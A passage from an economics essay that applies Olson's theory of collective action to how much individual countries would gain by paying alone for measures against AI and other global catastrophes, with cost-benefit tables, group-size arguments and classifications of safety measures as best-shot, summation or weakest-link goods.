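| The United States' | $49 billion | 3.4% | 0 | 100% |
| The United Kingdom's | $25 billion | 17% | 0 | 100% |
| Singapore's | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

In the $10 trillion case, the United States spends about half of what would be best for the world but removes nearly 97 percent of the removable risk. Spending the other $46 billion would halve the remaining removable risk 4.6 more times, but little of it is left by then. Because the United States stops early, the world loses a net gain of about $283 billion, less than 3 percent of the maximum possible.

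B does not appear in the formula for the spending shortfall, so the shortfall stays the same as the danger grows, provided the country spends anything. It therefore shrinks relative to the benefit at stake, and when that benefit is very large, a country acting alone could come close to the best result for the world.

In the $300 billion case, the United States does best by spending nothing. The first $1 billion would remove 6.7 percent of the removable risk, which is worth $20 billion to the world but only about $840 million to Americans. In general, a country does best by spending nothing whenever F × a × B is 1 or less, because even the first dollar spent returns at most a dollar to the country. The formula for the shortfall no longer applies, because it would require negative spending. The American shortfall is therefore $44 billion rather than the $46 billion the formula gives, but the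 United States buys no protection for the world.

Start-up costs can also make it best for a country to spend nothing. Olson expected the first unit of a shared good to be disproportionately expensive, because somebody may have to set up an organisation or build something large before anyone benefits. In the $10 trillion case, the United Kingdom spends $25 billion and gains $44 billion after subtracting that cost. If it first had to spend more than $44 billion on facilities that did nothing by themselves, its total cost would exceed its total benefit and it would do better to spend nothing, even though the marginal condition would still point to $25 billion.

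The rate a is much harder to establish than F. In Jones's model, spending one year's GDP removes anywhere from none to 99 percent of the removable risk, with 50 percent as the central value. At that central value, halving the removable risk would cost the United States about $30 trillion, roughly three thousand times the hypothetical $10 billion. The country would then spend less than is best for the world, by 4.6 years of its own GDP. Nobody seems to have good evidence for choosing between such different rates.

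When the sums are that large, each further dollar of consumption is harder to give up than the last, and Jones accounts for this. At the central values, which include an extinction risk of 1 percent, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. At a risk of 0.5 percent, it is 8.3 percent. Jones also finds cases where the best level is zero, mostly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. With the other central values unchanged, the formulas give zero when the risk is below about 0.25 percent.

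### Whether a larger group is less likely to act

Olson held that the larger a group is, the less likely it is to obtain even a minimal amount of a shared good, because each member's share of the gain tends to shrink and the members become harder to organise. By that reasoning, a group of 8.3 billion people in roughly 200 countries would seem to have poor prospects.

The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, replied that Olson was clearly right only about goods whose cost rises in proportion to the number of people sharing them. In one of their examples, a university department shares its computer terminals, and half the staff want to use one at any given time. A department of 10 therefore needs 5 terminals, and a department of 100 needs 50. One terminal costs $500 and gives its buyer a tenth of full access in the small department, but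 only a hundredth in the large one. To gain from buying it, the buyer would have to value full access at more than $5,000 in the small department and more than $50,000 in the large one.

Many goods cost the same however many people enjoy them, which economists call jointness of supply. A campaign for a tax loophole, for example, may cost as much if it benefits one company as if it benefits a thousand. In such cases, a person deciding whether to pay can ignore everyone else who would benefit, and a larger group is more likely to contain somebody who is willing. If each member has an independent 1 percent chance of being both willing and able to pay the whole cost, the chance that a group of n contains at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10 percent for a group of 10, 63 percent for a group of 100, and nearly 100 percent for a group of 1,000.

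Olson acknowledges this possibility in a long footnote, granting that if a good stays cheap enough for one person to buy while millions more people join the group, the large group will get a little of it. But he considers such cases empirically trivial and stresses that the amount supplied would be a minute fraction of the best amount. Oliver and Marwell regard jointness as common, especially in politics, where the cost of winning a policy does not depend on how many people will benefit from it. They make an exception for goods that cost more than any member would pay, which nobody supplies whether the group is large or small.

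The effect of group size on whether a country would pay alone depends on why the group is large. If the same programme protects more people at no extra cost, as when the population outside the United States doubled, the existing members gain as much as before. Oliver and Marwell's argument fits this case. Olson's fits the case where the same people are divided into more, smaller countries. If China broke up into ten equal countries, each would have 1.7 percent of the benefit instead of 17 percent, and would need a worldwide benefit-cost ratio of 59 instead of 6 to gain from paying alone.

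Their objection mostly strengthens the case for applying Olson's inequality to AI catastrophe. A method for keeping an AI system under human control costs about the same to develop whether it protects one country or all of them, so the billions of foreigners who would also benefit don't weaken one country's reason to pay for it alone. But Olson's original worry applies if the cost rises with the number of countries involved, as it might if one government had to pay to inspect AI laboratories around the world.

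The world has one short, well-known list of countries, so it is better to check whether any of the largest would gain enough to pay alone. The probability argument is less useful here because it concerns groups drawn at random from a large population. Oliver and Marwell's point about inequality is more relevant. In their example, computer users want a $125 program and would contribute $5 each on average. If all the users are alike, it takes 25 of them to buy it. If a few would give much more than the rest, it takes 15 in a group of 100 and only 7 in a group of 10,000. Countries differ far more in size than those users do in how much they would give. Even if no country would pay alone, two or three might have enough at stake to pay together.

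In more recent theoretical work, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024, *Organizing for Collective Action*) study groups that succeed only if a certain fraction of their members make a sacrifice. As the group grows very large, the chance of success approaches either one or zero, depending on how fast the required fraction falls. Conditions seem favourable for a programme that a single country can supply, because it needs only one payer however many countries there are.

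### Treating a country as one decision-maker

The calculations so far treat the United States as if it were a person with a gain of its own. *Formal Models of Collective Action* (Oliver 1993) uses the term "single-actor models" for theories that take a group's behaviour as given. The assumption needs some defence here, because Olson's main complaint against earlier theories was that they expected a group to act in its own interest just because all its members would gain from it.

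Russell Hardin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, calls the error a fallacy of composition: assuming that what is true of a group is true of its members, or the reverse. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and is worth $4.2 billion to Americans. The United States easily passes Olson's test, but the benefit is only $12 for each of its 349 million people. No American would pay $1 billion for a $12 benefit, and voluntarily sending the government $3, about one person's equal share of the cost, would make no noticeable difference, so Americans acting individually are a latent group by Olson's definition.

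Taxes avoid this problem, and Hardin explains why citizens might vote for them. They choose between a programme that all of them pay for and no programme at all. No citizen can vote for the others to pay without him, so he has good reason to support the programme if it is worth more than $3 to him. Hume drew a similar conclusion from the example of the wet meadow. He thought a thousand people could never agree to drain it together, but magistrates have an interest in the welfare of any large group of their subjects and don't need to consult anyone else. Hume thought this was how societies come to have bridges, harbours and armies.

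Officials who use cost-benefit analysis add up small gains across the whole population before comparing them with the cost, as the single-actor assumption requires. Shulman and Thornley describe this kind of analysis as already a standard tool of government.

The government may still choose the wrong programmes. Olson observed that people at a large meeting often fail to study the issues, because each has little effect on the decision and will live with the result whether or not they study. Voters face much the same situation with a risk this hard to judge. Small groups organise easily, so a handful of AI companies that expected to lose money from a safety rule could probably lobby against it more easily than 349 million people could lobby for it. Olson also remarked that states often have interests and ambitions apart from those of their citizens.

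Olson's inequality assumes that a government acts on the sum of its citizens' gains, but real governments may act on less. A rough correction is to count only part of those gains. If American officials responded to half of them, the United States would behave like a country with a 2.1 percent share, and the worldwide benefit-cost ratio would have to exceed 48 before it paid alone. A government might occasionally act on more than its citizens' gains, if it valued the prestige of leading or feared the blame for a disaster.

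## What the test gives in lives and dollars

Applying Olson's test requires knowing what a programme costs and how much risk it removes, neither of which can be derived from his theory. Shulman and Thornley estimate both for the United States. They count only American lives, so their cost-benefit analysis is in effect an Olson test.

### A $400 billion package for the United States

Shulman and Thornley list measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI catastrophe that the US government could fund for ten years. Most of the cost is $176.4 billion for a decade of the pandemic spending in the Biden administration's 2023 budget and $122.4 billion for a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. They also allow up to $10 billion for nuclear measures, up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and $0.8 billion for the body that runs the Biological Weapons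 Convention. The total is $319.6 billion, and they run the test at $400 billion, which leaves a margin.

They expect the package to lower the chance of a catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from about 1.85 to 1.75 percent.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An American's chance of dying if a catastrophe happens | 5 billion deaths among at most 9 billion people | 5/9 |
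| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per statistical life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting for ten years at 7% | $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |

Discounting means counting a future benefit for less than an immediate one. At 7 percent a year, a dollar of benefit ten years from now counts as 51 cents today. Americans get back about $1.60 for each dollar spent, so on these figures the United States gains even if it pays the whole cost.

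Most of the inputs are deliberately cautious. The $7 million is the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used for 2021, when its main figure was $11.8 million, and 7 percent was the highest discount rate in official use. The calculation also assumes that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only at the end of the decade. With the main figure, a 3 percent discount rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, over 20 times the cost. That is about twelve times the cautious result. The larger cut in risk multiplies the benefit by 5, and the other two changes together multiply it by about 2.5.

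The package also passes if the government counts only people already alive. They would receive about 80 percent of the years of American life saved, which leaves a benefit of $517 billion. The result is less secure if the government values years of healthy life instead of lives. At $100,000 a year, the benefit is about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American health analysts often cite, the package as a whole would fail, although Shulman and Thornley think many of its parts would still pass and argue that the threshold is out of date.

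Under the same assumptions, a 0.1-point cut in risk prevents 5 million expected deaths worldwide. At $7 million each, after discounting, that is worth $17.8 trillion, or 44 times the cost. Americans receive 3.6 percent of this benefit, slightly less than their actual share of the world's population because the calculation uses round population figures. At that share, the United States gains by paying for a programme alone if it returns more than $28 to the world for each dollar spent (the 1/F threshold), and this one returns $44.

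Shulman and Thornley also describe a measure that achieves the same 0.1-point cut for $1 trillion. The world would still gain nearly 18 times the cost, but Americans would gain only $646 billion, so they would lose by paying alone. Splitting the cost with one other country might be enough to make it worthwhile. If China values a life at about $1.07 million, a similarly cautious figure for its income, it would gain about $427 billion, and the two countries together would gain slightly more than $1 trillion. The need for a partner depends on these cautious figures, however. At $13.7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's more recent figure, Americans would gain $1.26 trillion, so the United States could justify paying for the measure by itself.

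### The AI part of the package

A bundle can pass the test even if some of its parts would fail. Pandemic measures account for 94 percent of the itemised cost here, and they have a separate justification. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points would be worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost less than that and to do more. Pandemics on that scale happen about once a century, so that argument doesn't rest on forecasts of an unprecedented event. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and Shulman and Thornley do not say how much of the 0.1-point reduction comes from the AI work.

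The calculation can run backwards instead, from the cost to the smallest cut in risk that would repay it. If 0.1 points is worth $646 billion to Americans, then $10 billion buys enough to break even at

(10 / 646) × 0.1 ≈ 0.0015 percentage points

That is about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, or roughly 2,800 expected American lives saved. It is also 1.5 percent of the risk reduction that the whole package is supposed to achieve, while the programme takes 3 percent of the itemised money. The programme has to remove about 1/700 of the decade's AI risk, if that risk is 1.05 percent, which is Ord's estimate for the century spread evenly.

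A larger budget has to achieve proportionally more to pass the test. The table's cautious columns use $7 million per life and a 7 percent discount rate, and its central columns use $13.7 million and 3 percent.

| AI budget | Cut needed, cautious values | Fraction of a 1.05% risk | Cut needed, central values | Fraction of a 1.05% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.0015 points | 0.15% | 0.0005 points | 0.05% |
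| $100 billion | 0.015 points | 1.5% | 0.005 points | 0.5% |
| $400 billion | 0.062 points | 5.9% | 0.022 points | 2.1% |
| $1 trillion | 0.15 points | 15% | 0.054 points | 5.1% |
| $3.06 trillion | 0.47 points | 45% | 0.17 points | 16% |

The $1 trillion row represents spending $100 billion a year for a decade. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of American GDP, straightforward to justify. The last row represents spending 1 percent of American GDP a year for ten years. With the cautious values, removing the entire 1.05 percent risk would be worth $6.8 trillion to Americans, so no larger budget could pass the test, however well the government spent it.

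Current spending is far below the amount in any of these rows. A 2025 New York Times article, reprinted in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in the previous year. The software engineer Stephen McAleese derived the estimate from grant databases. Even the $10 billion programme, at $1 billion a year, would spend about ten times as much.

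### Which other countries would pass

Any government can run the $400 billion calculation with its own population. The table shows the value of a statistical life at which each country would break even, beside the range of national estimates already described. It keeps the 7 percent discount rate and assumes that each country could buy the same 0.1-point cut in risk for the same money, which is doubtful for most of them.

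| | Expected lives saved at home | Break-even value per life | Estimates of the actual value | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 821,000 | $0.96 million | $0.3–1.7 million | Only at the top of the range |
| China | 785,000 | $1.0 million | $1.4–4.1 million | Yes |
| United States | 194,000 | $4.1 million | $9.6–13.7 million | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 39,000 | $20 million | about $3–7.5 million | No |

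China passes the test with every estimate, though sometimes narrowly. The American calculation valued a life at $7 million, about half the current official figure of $13.7 million. Reducing China's value of $2.1 million, at market exchange rates, by the same proportion gives $1.07 million, barely above break-even. India would save more of its own people than China would, but it passes only at the purchasing-power value of $1.7 million, which is the right one only if the programme needs few imports.

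The European Union would need a value of $3.2 million, less than a quarter of the American value, so it would probably pass the test if its members paid jointly. Japan would need $11.6 million, close to the American value, and would probably fail because Japanese incomes are well below American ones. Singapore would need $240 million, so it would fail.

Which countries pass depends on the assumed cut in risk. If the package removed 0.5 points instead of 0.1, each break-even value would be a fifth as large. India would then pass on every estimate. Britain's break-even value would be $4 million, so Britain would pass on the estimate of $7.5 million but fail on the official value of about $3 million.

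For the $10 billion AI programme alone, China needs a cut in risk of about 0.0012 percentage points if it values a life at $2.1 million. India needs about 0.006 points at $0.4 million, and Britain about 0.017 at its official value. Britain would therefore gain by paying for the whole programme itself if the programme removed 1.6 percent of a 1.05 percent risk. That condition is harder to meet than the American one but hardly absurd, even though Britain has under 1 percent of the world's population.

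### Spending as a share of GDP

Jones does not cost any particular programme. Before turning to the full model, he approximates the best share of income to spend:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the fraction of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. V is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of consumption. With η at 0.01, δ at 1 percent and V at 180, the right side is 1.8 percent, so s is about 1.8 percent of GDP.

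The full model replaces the guess about η with the formula for diminishing returns described earlier. Its central assumptions are that spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, that spending a year's GDP lowers the risk to 0.75 percent, that a life is worth $10 million, that the danger arrives after ten years, and that future generations have no weight. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk from zero to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

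These results have become the best-known numbers on the subject, but they are hard to reconcile with the value of life they assume. At its central values, the March 2025 version of the paper recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Over ten years that adds up to 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per American. The spending lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction of 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 to each person, about a quarter of the cost.

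The reason seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones treats the ten years as one period and measures spending against income for the whole period, but enters the value of a life as 180 years of consumption. In ten-year periods it should be 18. If both sides use the same unit, optimal spending at the central values is zero, and a rough calculation suggests it would be zero in most of the simulations too. His simpler estimate, that eliminating a 1 percent risk might justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year for twenty years, does not have this problem. It is a ceiling, though, because it assumes the money removes all of the risk.

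The corrected formula still supports heavy spending, but only at a higher starting risk. With the other central values unchanged, the first dollar pays for itself once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the lower of the median answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the formula gives an optimal spending level of about 8 percent of GDP a year. Someone who accepts the survey can therefore still reach a figure like the famous one, but reaching it from a risk of 1 percent would require spending to be more effective than the model's central value.

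### Whose GDP the model spends

Jones sets both population and GDP equal to 1, so his equations don't represent any particular country. But his money values are all American, including consumption of $56,000 per person. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that Jones does not specify who would do the spending. She suggests a natural extension in which each national government spends on behalf of its own citizens in proportion to its GDP.

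On her reading, spending a year of world GDP would remove half of the removable risk, while spending a year of American GDP would remove about 17 percent of it. The table shows how this changes the results of the corrected formula, assuming that every country values life at the same multiple of its income.

| Who spends | Removable risk that a year of the spender's GDP eliminates | Starting risk at which the first dollar pays |
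|---|---|---|
| All countries together | 50% | 2.4% |
| The United States alone | 17% | 9% |
| China alone | 11% | 14% |

The United States would then have a reason to act alone only if the starting risk were at least about 9 percent, which is near the survey's higher median and far above the model's 1 percent. If a year of American GDP could by itself remove half of the removable risk, the US threshold would be 2.4 percent.

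### Forecasters who expect less danger

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, in which more than 200 people spent four months forecasting catastrophes. Some were specialists in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The specialists gave a 5 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 0.73 percent. The estimates for the same event by 2030 were 0.35 and 0.01 percent.

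The forum post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the superforecasters' numbers. At $7 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, a 1 percent relative cut in AI risk up to 2050 is worth $8.4 billion to the United States. It is worth $217 billion to the whole world if every life is given the American value. The author had not checked the calculations and stressed that the post was a personal view.

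A 1 percent relative cut in the 1.05 percent AI risk used earlier would be worth about $68 billion to Americans, eight times the post's $8.4 billion. Most of the difference comes from the number of deaths. The earlier estimate assumes 5 billion deaths, more than half of humanity, while the post counts only a tenth, the threshold in the tournament's question. The post's figure is therefore a lower bound, as the post acknowledges. The superforecasters' risk estimate is also lower than 1.05 percent, although it covers a period nearly three times as long.

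On these numbers, a $10 billion AI programme breaks even for Americans if it removes 1.2 percent of the risk up to 2050, while a $400 billion programme would have to remove almost half. Only the smaller programme could plausibly break even. The result depends even more on the end date than on the budget. Up to 2030, a 1 percent cut in the risk is worth only about $0.2 billion, so the $10 billion programme would have to remove about half of the risk. With the specialists' forecast for 2050, a 1 percent cut is worth about $58 billion, and the same programme would need to remove less than a fifth of 1 percent of the risk.

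Superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, so those records are weaker evidence of how well they can forecast an unprecedented event decades away. Their forecasts also date from 2022, before most of today's AI systems existed. The specialists' estimates may be too high, since people who already worry about a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it. It is not obvious which group to trust, but even the lower forecast would justify an American programme many times larger than what the whole world spent on AI safety in 2024.

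### How much risk the money removes

All of these calculations multiply a fairly well-known value by an assumed cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their assumed cut of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They imagine an enormous number of worlds that match everything known about this one and differ wherever people are uncertain. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, which they call a low bar. The thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture, but it restates the 0.1 points and gives no evidence for them.

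Jones also has no data to narrow his wide range for what spending a year's GDP would achieve, and his slides list the effectiveness of mitigation as missing from the simple calculation. The Stanford Graduate School of Business likewise accepts that the unknowns rule out an exact figure for spending.

Jones compares AI with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who was speaking for himself, responded to this comparison in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. He argued that the deaths and the costs were clear in the pandemic, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He also questioned whether spending on safety can be separated from the pace of AI development,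 because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. If a safety rule delays useful AI systems, the lost benefits are part of its cost, and a calculation that includes only government spending understates that cost.

Some estimates measure what complete safety from AI would be worth, although a government cannot buy complete safety at any known price. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, compares a world with risky AI to one in which AI is certain to be safe. It finds that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even at the very low probability that the AI researcher Yann LeCun assigns to it.

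The best reply to the sceptics is that a small programme can justify its cost even if it reduces the risk very little. On the cautious values, a 15 percent chance of removing 1 percent of a 1.05 percent risk is enough to justify $10 billion for Americans. Shulman and Thornley add that governments have spent so little on these dangers that the cheapest opportunities are still available. They expect returns to fall steeply after that, partly because measures overlap. In their example, two precautions would each halve a 1 percent risk from engineered pathogens if used alone. The first one adopted removes 0.5 percentage points, but the second removes only 0.25 because it halves the remaining risk. Evidence that the first $10 billion is well spent would therefore be weak evidence that the next $100 billion would be.

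This reply holds only if the programme lowers the risk on balance. Safety techniques often make AI systems more capable too. If that brought dangerous systems forward by enough, the spending would raise the risk, and a low break-even point would not justify it. It seems more likely that well-chosen safety work does some good, but that is a judgement about how AI development works, which the cost-benefit analysis cannot establish.

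The amount of risk each dollar removes is far more uncertain than population shares or the value of American lives. Shulman and Thornley's package removes 0.25 percentage points of risk per trillion dollars. At Jones's central values, removing 0.25 points takes a year of GDP, about $30 trillion for the United States, so each dollar achieves about a thirtieth as much. At Shulman and Thornley's rate, spending $10 billion on reducing AI risk would save about 4,500 expected American lives, worth $16 billion on the cautious values, and the United States would gain by paying alone. On Jones's values, the same spending would save about 400, worth $4 billion at $10 million each, and the United States would lose, even assuming that the first dollars achieve the most and that the catastrophe kills everyone.

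## What one country's effort can achieve

Olson's test assumes that a country that pays for a risk reduction will get it. The United States can pay for American research, but it can't make a Chinese laboratory use the results. A rule that slows American developers may achieve little if developers elsewhere carry on. How much one country can do alone depends on how the efforts of different countries combine, and on whether the country is spending money or slowing its own developers.

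### Best-shot, summation and weakest-link goods

Economists traditionally treated every public good as a summation good, whose amount is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. The amount of a best-shot good is the largest single contribution, and the amount of a weakest-link good is the smallest, as when each person looks after one link of a chain.

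Suppose countries A, B and C make efforts of 6, 3 and 1 units. The table shows the protection everyone gets, and how much that protection rises if one country adds 2 units.

| | Best-shot | Summation | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| A adds 2 units | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| B adds 2 units | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| C adds 2 units | 0 | +2 | +2 |

Suppose also that a unit of effort costs $15 billion, and that a unit of protection is worth $100 billion to the world, including $20 billion to A's people. If the good is best-shot or summation, A spends $30 billion on 2 more units and gains $40 billion, so it passes Olson's test. If the good is weakest-link, A spends the same $30 billion and gains nothing, even though its share of the benefit is still 20 percent.

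A could instead pay for C's 2 extra units, and would gain $40 billion even from a weakest-link good. But B and C would then both be at 3 units, so A would have to pay for both to raise protection further. Each further unit would cost A $30 billion and gain it $20 billion, so A would stop there. With a weakest-link good, a country has to compare its gain with the cost of raising other countries' efforts, and this cost grows with the number of countries that lag behind. C also has to accept the help and use it as intended.

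Hirshleifer found that undersupply tends to be milder for weakest-link goods than for summation goods, and worse for best-shot goods. Suppose a unit of weakest-link protection costs each of three identical countries $5 billion and is worth $8 billion to each. A country that refuses to pay loses the protection, so each has good reason to pay if the others do. If the good is instead best-shot and a single country would have to spend $20 billion to provide it, none will, although it would be worth $24 billion to the three together. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory on people who contributed one after another in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed it.

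The weakest-link case is less reassuring for real countries because they differ widely, and the country that gains least from protection, or believes least in the danger, sets the level of protection for everyone. Inequality between countries helps with best-shot goods, as it does in Olson's privileged groups.

### Which AI measures one country can supply

AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applied a longer list of types by the economist Scott Barrett. Barrett adds mutual restraint, where countries must all refrain from doing something, and coordination, where they must all do the same thing, such as adopt one standard. AI Impacts classed the technical problem of making a superintelligent system safe as best-shot, like asteroid defence, and expected governments to make a substantial attempt at it if they were not racing one another. It classed protection against one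 country seizing the benefits of such a system as mutual restraint, and thought that avoiding a race would need restraint too. AI Impacts assumed that governments would lead AI development, but acknowledged that they did not at the time.

Blomquist and colleagues divide the technical work more finely. Breakthroughs in robustness, or in mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification, are best-shot goods. Common standards for safety testing are a summation good and need broad participation, partly because developers might otherwise move to countries with looser rules. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link good, since unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. They have no separate category for restraint, although they describe competition between states as a prisoner's dilemma.

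The two classifications differ partly because they cover different measures and partly because they rest on different views of how a catastrophe would happen. The best effort would matter most if the first developer to solve the control problem could then protect the whole world, but the worst effort would matter most if one careless developer could cause a disaster that nobody else could contain.

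Careful development by every laboratory is only approximately a weakest-link good, though it is usually described as one. Suppose three developers independently pose risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points over a decade, for a total of almost exactly 2 percent. If the most careful developer halves its risk, the total falls by 0.1 points whatever the others do, so the reductions add up as in a summation good. But even if the two careful developers eliminated their risks, 1.5 points would remain. The more the risk is concentrated in one careless developer, the closer the good comes to being weakest-link.

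Published safety research is best-shot only if developers adopt it. Suppose American researchers discover a technique that halves the risk from any developer that uses it. If only the two careful developers adopt it, the total risk falls by 0.25 points. If the careless one does too, it falls by about 1 point. A country that paid for the research expecting the full reduction would get only about a quarter of it if the careless developer didn't adopt the technique. Research is also uncertain, so a second effort can be useful even when only the best result counts. If one team has a 60 percent chance of finding the technique and another has an independent 30 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 72 percent.

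The forum post *Best practices already exist* argues that the main bottleneck is now adopting known safety practices, not discovering better ones. If so, more research by one country would achieve less than the best-shot label suggests. One obstacle to adoption is what developers sometimes call the "alignment tax", the computing power and time that safety work takes away from making a system more capable. A developer has much less reason to adopt a safety technique if doing so would put it six months behind a rival.

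Governments may also hesitate to share safety techniques that would make a rival's systems more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) add that joint work might reveal secrets or let a rival plant a hidden weakness in shared software. They see shared protocols and ways to verify other developers' activities as relatively suitable for cooperation. They also describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union, its main adversary, basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Some AI safety techniques may be similarly safe to share, but reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system using people's ratings of its answers, made AI systems more useful as well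 as safer.

Emergency preparation doesn't fit neatly into any one type. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it suffers from free riding, since its costs fall on whoever slows down, limits a product's use or maintains spare capacity. One laboratory's plan may also conflict with the plans of cloud providers or governments. Mengesha proposes a public registry where all three would file their plans for specified emergencies. One government could pay for the registry, but its value would depend on who filed plans.

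### Share of the harm and share of the cause

A country's share of the benefit, F, is also its share of the harm if a catastrophe happens. F does not measure how much of the danger comes from that country. Blomquist and colleagues note that most risks may originate in a few countries while the consequences fall on everyone.

The strongest AI systems come mainly from the United States. *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (Artificial Analysis, September 2026) gives Anthropic's leading model a score of 58 on an index that combines benchmark results. Anthropic's next model scored 56, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 53 earlier that month. The best downloadable models are Chinese. Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its newest model, according to *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, September 2026).

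Computing power is concentrated too. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that about 75 percent of the computing performance in their dataset was in the United States and about 15 percent in China. These shares are rough, because the dataset ended in early 2025 and covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing performance. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 946 megawatts, as the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026.

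Let c be the fraction of the worldwide risk that comes from developers under a country's control. If the worldwide risk is p and the country's rules remove a fraction r of the risk from its own developers, the worldwide risk falls by

r × c × p

Nobody has measured c. Computing power is an imperfect guide to it, because a careless developer with fewer chips might be more dangerous than a careful one with many. Suppose c is 60 percent for the United States and 1 percent for India, the worldwide risk is 1.05 percent over a decade, and each country adopts rules that remove a tenth of the risk from its own developers.

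| | American rules | Indian rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in worldwide risk | 0.063 points | 0.00105 points |
| Expected deaths prevented worldwide | 3.15 million | 52,500 |
| Expected American deaths prevented | 132,000 | 2,200 |
| Expected Indian deaths prevented | 561,000 | 9,300 |

The American rules prevent sixty times as many deaths as the Indian ones, although India has over four times as many people. Indians also gain more from the American rules than Americans do. Under the cautious values used earlier, which put a 0.1-point reduction at $646 billion for Americans, the American rules are worth about $407 billion to the United States. The rules would pass Olson's test at any cost below that, if they work as assumed.

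Hosting the developers therefore gives the United States more power to reduce the risk than its population suggests, but not a correspondingly larger reason to use it. About 96 percent of the expected deaths from risks created by American developers are abroad. Suppose an American company wants to release a system that would raise the worldwide risk by 0.01 percentage points, which amounts to 500,000 expected deaths, 21,000 of them American. At $13.7 million per life, a government that counted only American deaths would value the harm at $288 billion, and would allow the release if it expected Americans to gain more than that. Counting every death at the same value would put the harm at $6.85 trillion.

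Some of the risk that a country removes at home may reappear elsewhere. Developers may move abroad to escape strict rules, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight." Foreign developers might also win the customers that American companies lose, and spend the extra income building more powerful systems. If half of the risk removed in the United States reappeared abroad, the American rules would be worth $204 billion to Americans instead of $407 billion. If foreign developers were so much less careful that the rules added more risk abroad than they removed at home, the rules would make Americans less safe.

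A large country can also affect developers beyond its borders. Bucknall and colleagues mention the American export controls that restrict China's access to the most advanced chips. These controls give the United States more influence over the risk, but they are meant to preserve its advantage in AI, and China may well respond by trying harder to catch up.

### Paying for safety and holding back

A government can reduce AI risk by funding research or inspections, or by making its own developers slow down. Both have drawbacks, but slowing down also risks losing the country's lead to a rival, which funding research usually does not.

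From the world's point of view, most of that loss is a transfer. If an American company loses $50 billion in sales to a Chinese one, Americans are worse off by about as much as the Chinese are better off. A government that counts only its own people counts the loss and ignores the gain. Let C be the cost to the world of a slowdown, all of it borne by the country that slows down, and let P be what that country loses to others. The country gains only if the worldwide benefit exceeds

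(C + P) / F

If C and P are both $50 billion, the United States loses $100 billion. Since it receives 4.2 percent of the worldwide benefit, that benefit would have to be about $2.4 trillion for the United States to break even, which is 48 times the cost to the world instead of the usual 24.

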